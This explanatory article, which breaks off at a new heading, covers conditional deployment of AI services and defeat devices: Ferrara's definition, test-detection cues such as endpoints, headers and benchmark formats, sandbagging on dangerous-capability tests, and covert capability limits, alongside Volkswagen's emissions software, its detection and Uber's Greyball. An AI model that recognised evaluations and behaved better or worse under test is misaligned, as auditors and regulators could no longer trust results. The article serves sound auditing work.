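# Intermittent deployment of harmful capabilities and how auditors detect it

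## What conditional deployment is and how it works

Conditional deployment is the practice of enabling a software behaviour only when a chosen condition holds, such as a date, a region or a type of user. The company that runs the product and controls what each user receives, called the deployer, can usually change the condition from its own servers after release. Most conditional deployment is routine engineering. It becomes a problem for inspectors when the behaviour is harmful and the condition prevents them from seeing it, because a test shows only what the product did under the test conditions. In the best-known case, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions only while the test ran. An online service can do something similar by changing a server setting, then reverse the change an hour later.

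### The path of one request

Suppose a network engineer in Lyon pastes server code into an AI chatbot and asks for a working exploit, to prove to a manager that a flaw in the code needs fixing. Before any model starts to reply, the service's software has classified the user several times, in an order that varies between services.

Conditional deployment starts when the server looks up the user's plan, permissions and stated age. It may also infer other details. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*, the system's signals include how long the account has existed and when its owner is usually active. Accounts that look like a minor's automatically get extra safeguards, so two people who type the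 same words may be subject to different safeguards.

The next check, geofencing, confines a behaviour to a place, typically by reading the user's network address or billing country. Age prediction was geofenced at first. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces age prediction for ChatGPT safety controls* reported that the EU launch would follow some weeks after the first rollout, to account for regional requirements. During those weeks, the engineer in Lyon and a colleague in Chicago could have been using versions of ChatGPT with different safeguards.

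The server also reads its feature flags, which are server-side settings that turn a function on or off for chosen users without a new release. In the code, a flag is little more than an "if" statement around the function, as *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020) explains. Large companies use huge numbers of flags. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that controls Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps. The largest of these apps has more than 4,300 groups of remote settings, with some 26,000 parameters, and Meta's developers change over 2,700 values on an average workday. The phone requests its settings, and Meta's server computes them from the user and the request, according to @Scale's *Mobile Configuration at Meta*.

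About two-fifths of Meta's parameters belong to A/B tests, experiments that give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product. An AI service can also run such tests, and an engineer who sends it a request cannot tell which group the request is in.

Next the service picks a model and attaches a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. Users who select the same model name can get different models. In August 2026, ChatGPT subscribers who chose GPT-5.6 Sol began to receive an updated version, while people who chose the same name in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, continued to receive the July version. OpenAI disclosed this difference in *GPT-5.6* (2026).

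Filters come last in this example, and many are classifiers, separate AI systems that scan for misuse. Anthropic, another large AI developer, put several around Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request in the company's own apps, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who reach Fable 5 through the API, the interface for other people's programs, get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). An auditor who tests only through the API, without a fallback, would therefore see refusals where app users get responses from Opus 4.8.

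Whether the engineer gets the exploit depends mostly on who the engineer is. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, in testing, responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work. Vetted defenders can use the same model without its outer filters, and that version responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and reserves for a more select tier, responded to 95%. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from changing the model rather than removing the filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes both tiers publicly.

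A test result therefore applies to a particular configuration, meaning the model together with its system prompt, filters, routing, tools and flags, as one user receives it. Anthropic likewise calls Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, which have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), "two configurations" of one model.

### Triggers

A trigger is the condition that switches a behaviour on or off. The simplest trigger is time. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced that subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost through 22 June and would need usage credits after that. If a harmful behaviour followed a similar timetable, the only evidence left for an inspector who arrived on 23 June would be logs held by the deployer.

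A deployment limited to one region can reach many people and still leave most users unaffected. *Secret to Facebook's hacker engineering culture*, a blog post by LaunchDarkly, which sells feature-flag software, describes launching a feature in one entire country, collecting the results and withdrawing it, all without most Facebook users noticing.

A feature can also be limited to finer user segments, such as paying customers, minors, owners of an old phone, the company's own staff, or a random sample of all users. Some of these conditions are meant to last. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) distinguishes the short-lived flags that developers use for releases and experiments from long-lived ones, such as flags that reserve a function for premium users or let operators quickly shut down a misbehaving feature.

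The same lookups can also identify an inspector. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) lists several signs that could reveal that an AI model is being tested, including the API endpoint, the request headers, the typical format of a benchmark question and conversational hints that the user is a researcher. An auditor who always works from the same registered account or office network provides another such sign. An audit channel is any account, interface or test bench that an auditor uses to observe the system and that the deployer can recognise.

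### Two kinds of switch

A test-detecting switch is triggered by signs of a test or an inspector. An exposure-limiting switch keeps the behaviour so rare or so local that a test is likely to miss it, without having to detect the test.

A feature can reach very few users even when no one intends to hide it. Guo and colleagues give the example of a developer who turns on an experimental button for 0.01% of users, tests variants of it for months, finds that it hurts business metrics and removes it. Most users never see the button. During the first stage, an outsider with 100 randomly chosen accounts would have about a 1% chance of seeing it on at least one of them.

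Meta's engineers have this difficulty with their own products. Software companies usually try a change on a small number of devices first, but Guo and colleagues found that these small trials do not work well for mobile apps. Many bugs appear only on a few types of phone, or in functions that few people use during the trial, so Meta runs unusually large trials. An outside auditor with a handful of accounts and no access to the servers has much more difficulty.

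The two switches call for different remedies. Disguising inspectors as ordinary customers helps against a test-detecting switch, because the deployer cannot tell when it is being tested, but it does not make a rare behaviour more likely to appear in the sample. Using more accounts in more places helps against an exposure-limiting switch, but not against a test-detecting one if the accounts all share a feature the deployer can recognise.

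### Ferrara's definition of a defeat device in AI

In vehicle law, a defeat device is a component or piece of software that weakens emission controls in normal use even though the vehicle passes its test. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, applied the term to AI in June 2026. Under Ferrara's definition, a system must meet three conditions. M stands for the AI system and φ for its score on the test's stated pass criterion.

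1. A discriminator: some measurable property π of the input turns up at a different rate in tests than in ordinary use, P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π).
2. A concealed swap: the output differs systematically with that property, M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), and neither the model nor its operator has declared π as a trigger.
3. A gap: the system scores better in tests than in use, E_eval[φ(M)] − E_deploy[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0.

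"Better" here means better by the stated criterion, which Ferrara distinguishes from the test's purpose. A model that deliberately does badly on a test for dangerous skills meets the criterion for release but defeats the test's purpose, which is to measure those skills accurately.

A declared safety filter does not meet the definition. The operator has announced the trigger and wants refusals in both tests and ordinary use, so the second and third conditions fail. A concealed version swap would qualify, for example if a deployer secretly sent every request from a certifier's account to a cautious model and everyone else's to a looser one under the same product name. The account is the discriminator, the change of model is the swap, and the certifier's favourable result is the gap. Ferrara places Meta's Llama-4 Maverick in this class because the version on a public leaderboard was not the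 version Meta released.

The definition does not cover a switch that only limits how many accounts see a harmful behaviour. Ferrara describes the discriminator as something that detects an evaluation, and a flag that shows the behaviour to a random 0.01% of accounts does not detect one. Affected accounts are as common among randomly drawn testers as among the public, so the expected gap between the two groups is zero. The auditor misses the behaviour because the sample is too small to include an affected account.

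Regional switches are a borderline case. If a behaviour runs only in Brazil and every auditor works from Brussels, the rates under audit and in ordinary use differ, so Ferrara's first inequality holds even though no software checks for a test. The inequality therefore covers more cases than the wording of the definition, and a regulator who adopted the definition would have to choose between them. Neither version covers a switch that activates rarely and at random.

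### Telling ordinary practice from evasion

The mechanism alone does not show whether a company is using conditional deployment honestly. In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small share of users and widens the share as long as no faults appear. The flags that control the rollout could also restrict a harmful behaviour to 0.01% of users permanently. A geofence that keeps a product within local law could also hide something from one regulator.

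Disclosure is probably the easiest thing to check, though it comes in degrees. Fable 5 originally had an extra safeguard that weakened its help with building frontier AI models without notifying the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its trigger counts as declared under Ferrara's second condition, but a researcher could still have received a deliberately weakened answer and recorded it as the model's best.

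*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. The company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because outsiders can probe it, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one could be narrower and ship sooner. After a day of criticism, Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff and promised to show users a notice every time.

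Conditions that respond to risk also differ from those that respond to scrutiny. Extra safeguards for minors respond to risk, and would make just as much sense without a regulator. A deployer that gives safer answers to accounts registered at a ministry is responding to scrutiny, since its only reason to do so is that the ministry might be checking. Regional law is harder to classify because a legal duty is itself a kind of scrutiny. A deployer that turns off a function only in the countries that ban it is obeying their law, and it misleads nobody as long as it doesn't present results from those countries as true of the product everywhere.

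Some flags don't affect what an inspector is measuring, such as one that changes the colour of a button during a privacy inspection. But a flag that pauses data collection during that inspection ruins it, whatever engineering reason the deployer gives.

Intent is the hardest part to establish from outside, and Ferrara leaves it out of the definition on purpose, so that inputs and outputs are enough to apply it. An episode from spring 2026 shows how little a pattern of behaviour can reveal about motive. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

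- a lower default level of reasoning effort, from 4 March to 7 April;
- a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, from 26 March to 10 April;
- a limit on answer length in the system prompt, from 16 to 20 April.

Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce. An outsider would have struggled to distinguish this from deliberate intermittent switching. The dated record of changes explains the decline, and both the record and the explanation come from Anthropic.

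A switch that has stayed in place for a long time also doesn't prove much. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (2026) points out that developers intend most flags to be temporary and then forget to remove them. Documents are far better evidence, such as a targeting list that names inspectors or an instruction to turn something off before a visit.

### Installed switches and learned ones

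A deployer installs all the switches described so far. An AI model can also pick up conditional behaviour in training without anyone asking for it. Ferrara calls the first kind engineered and the second emergent. Of the thirty documented cases that Ferrara collected, nineteen are emergent and eleven engineered. Those counts are weak evidence of how common either kind is, because Ferrara chose the cases to fill out a grid, with at most two per cell. It is still suggestive that no case triggered by metadata, such as an endpoint or a system prompt, arose from training pressure alone, and that metadata is also the kind of trigger a deployer's servers can read most easily.

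An auditor who runs a copy of the weights can look for a learned behaviour, which is stored in them, but will not find a flag or routing rule, which stays on the deployer's servers. Some deliberate behaviour is also stored in the weights, because a deployer can train a hidden trigger into them.

Evidence about deployers' switches comes from several kinds of sources. Enforcement files on diesel engines and on companies that watched for officials can establish intent, because they may contain code and internal messages, but they cover only the deployers that were caught. Records of A/B tests and temporary settings show how briefly a behaviour can exist on a live platform. Comparisons of one service across accounts, places and dates can show that its behaviour differs, but seldom why. Mathematical analysis gives an upper limit on what a clean result from a given number of queries can rule out.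 Researchers who plant a conditional behaviour in an AI model know the right answer in advance, so they can count how often a detection method misses it, though the planted behaviour may not much resemble what a company would build.

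## Emissions defeat devices and how they were found

Volkswagen's diesel software is probably the best-documented test-detecting switch, because outsiders have both read its code and measured the cars' exhaust emissions. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the switch from the supplier's technical documents and from firmware, the software stored in a car's engine computer. The paper explains how the switch worked and why a standard laboratory test could not catch it.

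### What an engine maker gains

Diesel engines emit soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), and some measures that reduce one increase the other. Exhaust gas recirculation sends part of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers NOx but produces more soot. A filter collects the soot, and the engine has to run hot regularly to clean it. New York's attorney general alleged in a complaint against Volkswagen that the company's filter would last only about 50,000 miles under normal load, when the rules required 120,000. Recirculating less exhaust on the road reduced the strain on the filter but increased NOx emissions.

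Other equipment involves similar tradeoffs. A storage catalyst traps NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, and then the engine must burn a fuel-rich mixture for a few seconds to clear it, which wastes fuel and makes more soot. Larger engines often inject urea into the exhaust instead. This works better, but the car has to carry the fluid, which needs refilling. A maker that uses these controls less can therefore sell a car that burns less fuel or needs less servicing, which drivers notice, and they have no way to notice the NOx.

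Bernard, German and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Catching Defeat Devices* that Europe could avoid about 6,800 deaths a year if diesel cars and vans kept to their NOx limits on the road. They work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that helped expose Volkswagen.

### How a laboratory test gives itself away

In the standard test, a car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while the body stays still. A driver follows a set speed profile. The main American cycle, FTP-75, takes 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 mph. Regulators fix and publish these conditions so that any laboratory can repeat the test and treat every maker alike. Because the conditions are public, a programmer can also work out what readings the car's software will receive during a test.

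A defeat device can rely on a single difference between the test and the road. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engine control switched to a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the tests missed the excess emissions. The company paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars.

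The Cadillac switch's only mistake was to run the engine clean on ordinary roads when a driver left the air conditioning off. This did General Motors little harm, whereas a car that ran dirty in the laboratory would have failed the test. Contag and colleagues found the same design in Volkswagen's software, which started in test mode and left it only when something ruled out a test.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

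The code ran on an engine computer made by Bosch, a German supplier. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the software. Bosch wrote it, and each carmaker set the constants for its own models. In its documents, Bosch called Volkswagen's test-detecting function the "acoustic condition". The function's earliest known use was to adjust fuel injection.

The function worked in three stages.

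1. When the engine started, the software checked air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were very wide (−50 to 140°C for each fluid in one version), so almost any car entered test mode.
2. While the car was moving, the software looked for signs that no test was under way. Two early checks ended test mode once a set time had passed after the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough, or once the engine had turned a set number of times. From about May 2007 the software also compared the car's progress with stored test profiles.
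3. After any of these checks ruled out a test, the engine switched to its road settings.

The stored profiles did most of the work. Let *d(t)* be the distance the car had covered *t* seconds after it first passed a set speed. Each profile *i* had a lower limit *L_i(t)* and an upper limit *U_i(t)*, drawn around the progress of a car in an official test. A profile remained possible only while

L_i(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ U_i(s) at every moment s up to t.

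If the car went outside a profile's limits once, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the drive. Test mode ended when every profile had been ruled out. A commuter's car that happened to match the test for the first five minutes would run cleanly until the first long red light ended the match.

Volkswagen's versions compared the car's driving with five test profiles in 2007, seven by early 2009 and ten in some later firmware. Some of the later profiles were loose enough to fit many tests, and one matched ten known cycles, but loose limits also make it easier to mistake an ordinary drive for a test. Passat firmware dated December 2014 addressed this by also checking the steering wheel for the three loosest profiles. If the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees from centre for over a second, the software ruled the test out, because a car on rollers doesn't need steering. By then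 California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen.

The software stored the result as a single value, 1 for test mode and 0 for the road, which other parts of the engine software read. One part added a fixed correction to the quantity of fuel injected in test mode, but used a correction calculated from engine speed on the road. Elsewhere, the value could change how much exhaust the engine recirculated. Bosch's documents from mid-2005 list two subsystems that used the value, and a 2009 version lists ten.

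Contag and colleagues also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. Its software had two sets of rules for cleaning the storage catalyst, which the documents labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started, and only until the car had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, the car cleaned the catalyst less often. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. That may be literally true of a timer, which detects nothing about its surroundings. The timer still worked because standard tests end within about half an hour, so it is more like the exposure-limiting switches than Volkswagen's.

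### How investigators caught Volkswagen

The ICCT commissioned West Virginia University to measure the on-road emissions of diesel cars in the United States. It expected them to be cleaner than European ones because US NOx limits were stricter, and it was not looking for cheating. The university's engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them through Californian cities, on highways and in the hills. They also drove one of the cars, a Passat, to Seattle and back.

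The university published its results in May 2014. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx standard of 0.07 grams per mile, depending on the route, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the standard. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed at or below the standard, so faulty instruments were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high readings. Both Volkswagens passed when the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested them on its laboratory dynamometer. The tests did not show why the same cars passed in the laboratory but exceeded the standard on the road.

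CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the question to Volkswagen. According to the EPA's later notice, the company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions for about a year. In December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem. CARB tested updated cars and found only a limited improvement, so its engineers departed from the standard procedure and repeated one phase of the American test cycle on the dynamometer. NOx kept rising even though the catalyst was hot enough to work, which none of Volkswagen's explanations could account for.

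Unlike the university, the regulators could withhold approval of Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to them that the cars contained a defeat device. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September, covering about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since the 2009 model year. In it, the agency put road emissions at 10 to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen soon acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

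Outsiders ran the road tests, but it was Volkswagen that explained the results, under pressure, some sixteen months after the university published its figures. By then the cars had been on sale for over six years. Contag and colleagues, and separately the ICCT, later tried to find a method that depends less on a manufacturer's confession.

### Searching the firmware

Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff to look for the kind of switch Volkswagen used without running an engine. Any software that compares a drive with a test must store the test in some form, so CurveDiff searches the firmware for pairs of lookups that use the same elapsed time but different curves, then checks whether the two results feed into one range check. If they do, it extracts the curves, converts the published speeds of official test cycles into distances, and compares the two. It ignores the last tenth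 of each cycle, because some versions switched to road settings just before the test ended.

The researchers collected 963 firmware images from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify engines. CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 of them, averaging under two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406, or 44%. In 333 of these, at least one profile was active. The other 73 contained the code, but every profile was set so that no drive could match it. The researchers also traced the test-mode value into the control of exhaust recirculation. They found a possible connection in at least 268 images and confirmed in 247 that it changed the settings.

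These numbers do not measure the share of Volkswagen's cars with a working device, because the collection was not a random sample and one model could appear many times. The program's error rate is also unknown, because nobody had a list of correct answers to check its results against. Some of the images date from 2016, after the admission, but matching curves in them do not establish that those cars still polluted more on the road.

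CurveDiff also finds only the kind of device it was written to find. It would miss the Fiat timer, and Contag and colleagues acknowledge that a carmaker could recognize a test by speed or engine torque instead of distance. They could write the program only because they had first worked out the Volkswagen device by hand, with the help of leaked Bosch documents. However, what CurveDiff finds is stronger evidence of cheating than a high reading on the road, which can have many causes. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for an engine computer to store the outline of an official emissions test.

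### Changing one condition at a time

The ICCT's method needs no code. Bernard and colleagues set out seven steps and tried them on two Mercedes C-Class diesels, a C180 and a C200:

1. select a vehicle;
2. confirm that it pollutes more on the road than in its approval test, and that it is working properly;
3. fit the instruments;
4. test it in depth on the road;
5. test it in depth in the laboratory;
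6. summarise the data;
7. discuss the results with the manufacturer and repeat tests as needed.

Most of the detection happens in steps 4 and 5. The tester repeats the official test but changes something that should have little effect on a properly controlled engine, such as turning on the air conditioning or preparing the car differently. In other runs, the tester starts with a warm engine, lowers the air temperature or uses a different speed profile. If emissions jump, the software may be responding to the changed condition.

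After testing a car outside the official conditions, Bernard and colleagues also return it to them. If emissions were high outside those conditions and fall again, a defeat device is possible. If they stay high, suspicion is much stronger, because the current conditions no longer explain the high emissions, but some record of the earlier drive might. A car that pollutes heavily both inside and outside the official conditions is probably just broken.

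The C200 passed its official laboratory test with a 15% margin. In ordinary road driving it emitted 6.5 times the laboratory limit, and the C180 emitted 8.3 times. The researchers also drove the C200 around the same lap of a track 14 times, and NOx rose once the engine had warmed up. From the tenth lap the car injected less urea, although the driving and the amount of NOx leaving the engine had stayed about the same. This is hard to explain as a response to engine load, but a timer or a running total might explain it. In the laboratory, the C180 emitted more when the researchers lowered the air temperature to 12°C and then to 0°C.

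This method can reveal a switch that nobody has seen before, including one based on a timer, but it is slow and each test covers only one car. The results show a suspicious pattern but not the code or the motive behind it, so the last step is a conversation with the manufacturer. The manufacturer can reply that it had to weaken the emissions control to protect the engine, and whether that is a defence is a legal question.

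### What American and European law forbid

American rules begin with a broad category, the auxiliary emission control device. This is any element of design that senses something, such as temperature, speed or gear, in order to change how the emission controls operate. Such a device is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that may "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". There are four exemptions. A device is lawful if:

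- the official test substantially includes the conditions in which it works;
- it is needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident;
- it does no more than starting the engine requires;
- it applies only to emergency vehicles.

The EU's Regulation 715/2007 is worded similarly. Article 3(10) defines a defeat device by what it senses and by its effect in normal use, and Article 5(2) prohibits such devices. The exemptions cover engine starting, conditions the test already includes, and devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle.

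The two systems differed more in what makers had to disclose. An American applicant must list every auxiliary device, state what it senses and controls, justify any reduction in the effectiveness of the emission controls, and explain why the device is not a defeat device. Volkswagen's applications did not mention the test-detecting software. The EPA could therefore allege that the cars differed from the ones it had approved, in addition to alleging that they contained a defeat device. A duty to disclose gives the regulator something to check and makes omission itself a violation. The EU introduced a comparable duty only in 2016.

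Bernard and colleagues write that American agencies had issued many letters and rules on when a manufacturer may weaken emission controls, while European authorities had little guidance and generally accepted what manufacturers told them. They say it became clear after the Volkswagen scandal that most if not all makers of diesel cars in the EU used some type of defeat device. That conclusion depends on a broad definition of "defeat device", which carmakers dispute.

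### Controls that weaken outside a temperature range

Many European diesels recirculate less exhaust when the air outside is cold or hot. Engineers call the temperature range in which the controls work fully a thermal window. Carmakers argue that cold recirculated exhaust leaves deposits that can clog valves and eventually damage the engine. Critics reply that cold weather is normal in much of Europe, and that official tests ran in a laboratory at 20 to 30°C. A window that closely matches the laboratory's temperature range can have nearly the same effect as software that recognises the test, even though it responds only to temperature.

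In *GSMB Invest* (July 2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a temperature window that Volkswagen had included in the update meant to replace its original cheating software. The emissions controls worked fully only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. The court held that this was a defeat device because drivers in the EU commonly meet conditions outside those limits. It also held that the engine-protection exemption cannot cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year. In *CLCV* (December 2020), the court had already limited the exemption to immediate risks of damage that create a specific hazard while driving, which excludes gradual clogging and ageing.

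### The English ruling of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the High Court in London read the same European regulation much more narrowly. Lady Justice Cockerill ruled on claims by about 1.6 million people, using 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The claimants alleged around 40 types of defeat device. She rejected most of the main allegations, according to *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a summary the court published with the judgment.

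Under her definition, a defeat device "senses one or more parameters of the test (including its boundary)", and its purpose is to make the emission controls work better during a test than outside it. Claimants cannot establish a defeat device just by proving that a control works less well on the road. The definition covers software that recognises a test cycle and what the parties called boundary devices, which respond to the edges of the test conditions. It excludes an ordinary thermal window unless the maker intended the window to treat tests differently.

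*Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026) sets out the judge's reasons. It is by One Essex Court, a barristers' chambers whose members acted for Nissan and other carmakers. She thought this reading best fitted the regulation's language, context and purpose, and called it "the only workable solution". Both sides had agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road. Every engine behaves differently in different conditions, so a definition based on effect alone risks treating much ordinary calibration as suspect.

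*GSMB Invest* conflicted with the judge's conclusion, but it did not bind her because the Court of Justice decided it after Britain had left the EU's legal order. *CLCV* was decided a few days before the cut-off and did bind her. She declined to follow *GSMB Invest*, saying that it rested on a factual error by the court that had referred the case and that its legal reasoning was flawed. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, predicts that English and EU law will diverge as a result.

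The narrow reading can reasonably be disputed. Article 3(10) refers to normal driving and to sensing "any other parameter", and does not require that the parameter reveal a test. The engine-protection exemption would also rarely apply if the only forbidden devices were those designed to perform better under test, since such devices are rarely needed to protect an engine. But the broad reading leaves courts to decide how much variation is too much, and the evidence for deciding that was poor. Cockerill found that testing was difficult to interpret and that no method of isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory.

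She did find two prohibited devices. Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, a later decision on how the litigation should proceed, describes both:

- **Mercedes' coolant device**, in one sample vehicle, changed the temperature at which the engine regulated its coolant. It worked in test conditions, which the software checked through air temperature, oil temperature and air pressure. A timer let it run for slightly longer than the official European test. Mercedes' engineering expert had no credible explanation for it, and the company had removed it by a software update in December 2015.
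- **Peugeot-Citroën's split injection**, in two sample vehicles, divided the main injection of fuel into two parts. Its conditions coincided with the most demanding part of the test, the motorway phase. In a road test it operated for one second.

In both cases Cockerill inferred what the device was for largely from how it worked. Her finding on split injection shows how far that inference can go, because she accepted that the main purpose was to reduce noise and soot. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reported her view that the Mercedes coolant device did not make the emission controls less effective. That device broke the rules even though it had no proven effect on pollution, while controls that may have let out much more NOx did not break them. Ferrara's definition for AI, which requires a measured gap and ignores intent,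 would reverse both results.

Cockerill also worked out what would follow if a higher court preferred a broader definition. Normal driving would then mean air temperatures of 3 to 30°C, altitudes up to about 600 metres and no more than 95% of the engine's range of torque and speed. Many allegations would still fail because the device operated only outside those limits, or because the claimants had not proved that it weakened the controls. According to Constable's list, the unlawful devices would be one of the ten alleged against Mercedes, three of six against Peugeot-Citroën, and four of eight each against Renault and Nissan. By the claimants' count, 12 of the 20 sample vehicles would contain an unlawful device. Constable lists none for Ford, although the court's summary refers to devices in every lead manufacturer's cars.

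The claimants won one general point, that owners can sue a manufacturer directly for breaking the emissions regulation, though a defeat device does not automatically breach the contract of sale. On 8 October 2026 Cockerill refused them permission to appeal against her ruling (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). They can still apply to the Court of Appeal, and Leigh Day, one of the firms representing them, announced that they would (*Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). A separate trial on compensation for Mercedes owners was due to start on 9 November. Mercedes has told the court that it owes them nothing because they suffered no loss (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

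### What road testing fixed

Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a laboratory test. Volkswagen's method of recognizing a test would not work on the road, because traffic makes every trip different, so there is no fixed curve of time and distance for the software to match, and the driver has to steer. The Fiat timer would fail too, because the road test lasts at least 90 minutes.

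The road test, however, must finish within 120 minutes and stay within published limits on temperature and altitude, so a maker could still weaken the controls in the third hour of a drive or in severe cold. The English court's boundary devices applied the same idea to the older test. Portable instruments are also visible to the people being tested, and software could in principle look for signs of them, such as extra weight at the back of the car.

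A single trip is also a small sample. Bernard and colleagues drove the C200 four times on one route that met the road-test rules, and its emissions ranged from 2.6 to 7.3 times the laboratory limit. Any one of these trips would have revealed a problem, but a car nearer the limit could pass one day and fail another. The researchers could link part of the variation to air temperature only because they had also measured what was happening inside the engine.

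The EPA dealt with predictability more directly. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, it told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, without saying which. A carmaker can still guess what normal driving will involve, but can no longer program the details of the test into the car.

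## Companies that changed behaviour when officials or the press were watching

Volkswagen's software had to infer from a car's movements whether a test was under way. A company that runs an app or website has more information, since it already holds its users' payment details and locations and can learn when and how officials look at its service. Uber has admitted using a tool to refuse rides to city inspectors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of pausing a price-raising algorithm when the press and shoppers were paying most attention. According to internal Meta documents, staff removed scam ads from the searches that regulators were likely to run. The evidence is much stronger for Uber than for the other two companies.

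### Uber's Greyball

In December 2014, Uber began carrying passengers in Portland, Oregon, without permits. On the evening of 5 December, a city official at a downtown concert hall booked four Uber rides in half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. The city put this in an affidavit when it asked a federal court to halt the service, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017). Four cancellations in a row are odd, but a service in its first days might have been short of willing drivers.

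A better explanation came more than two years later, on 3 March 2017, when the New York Times reported that Uber had a tool called Greyball for recognising officials and keeping them out of its cars. According to Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017), Uber could ignore or cancel requests that came from near an enforcement agency, or from accounts whose credit cards seemed to belong to government workers. It could also show these people that no cars were available. Besides Portland, Uber used Greyball in Boston, Las Vegas and Paris, and in countries including Australia, China and South Korea.

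Greyball was part of a larger programme called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of service". Uber had created VTOS to exclude people it thought were misusing its service or targeting it improperly. Its general counsel had approved Greyball. A ride-hailing company needs some way to turn away dangerous passengers, but a tag on an account works the same way whether the account belongs to an attacker or an inspector. An outsider has to see whose accounts are tagged to know whether the company is using the tags for protection or evasion.

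On 15 March 2017 Portland's mayor and a city commissioner sent Uber and its rival Lyft a list of questions. Uber's first substantive answer, in April, left some of them out, and the city wrote back to say so. In a second answer, on 21 April, Uber's lawyers admitted that the company had used Greyball in Portland from 5 to 19 December 2014. Uber had tagged 17 rider accounts, and the city identified 16 of their owners as government officials. Greyball had blocked 29 ride requests.

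All 29 requests came from three people. The other 14 accounts had tags that never blocked a request, which suggests that Uber identified most of the officials before they tried to book. Uber stopped operating in Portland on 21 December 2014 because of the city's lawsuit, but the tags stayed in place until 24 April 2015. On that day Uber received a permit under a pilot scheme whose rules forbade companies to block officials from using their apps.

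Volkswagen's switch gave the laboratory a clean result, whereas Uber kept Portland's officers from getting rides, so they couldn't check the drivers' papers. This left evidence in the form of a sworn statement about four cancelled rides. A more careful company would have avoided that by sending the officers a driver who would pass inspection.

Uber told Portland that it had not used Greyball there since the pilot scheme began and would never try to evade regulators in this way again. The city announced its findings in September 2017 and imposed no fine. The Bureau of Transportation said that Uber had only partially complied with its requests, and recommended changing the city's code so that a company that deceives officials would face a fine or lose its permit. The US Department of Justice had meanwhile opened a criminal investigation. Lyft denied ever using such a tool, and the city found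 no evidence to the contrary.

### Portland's two kinds of inspection

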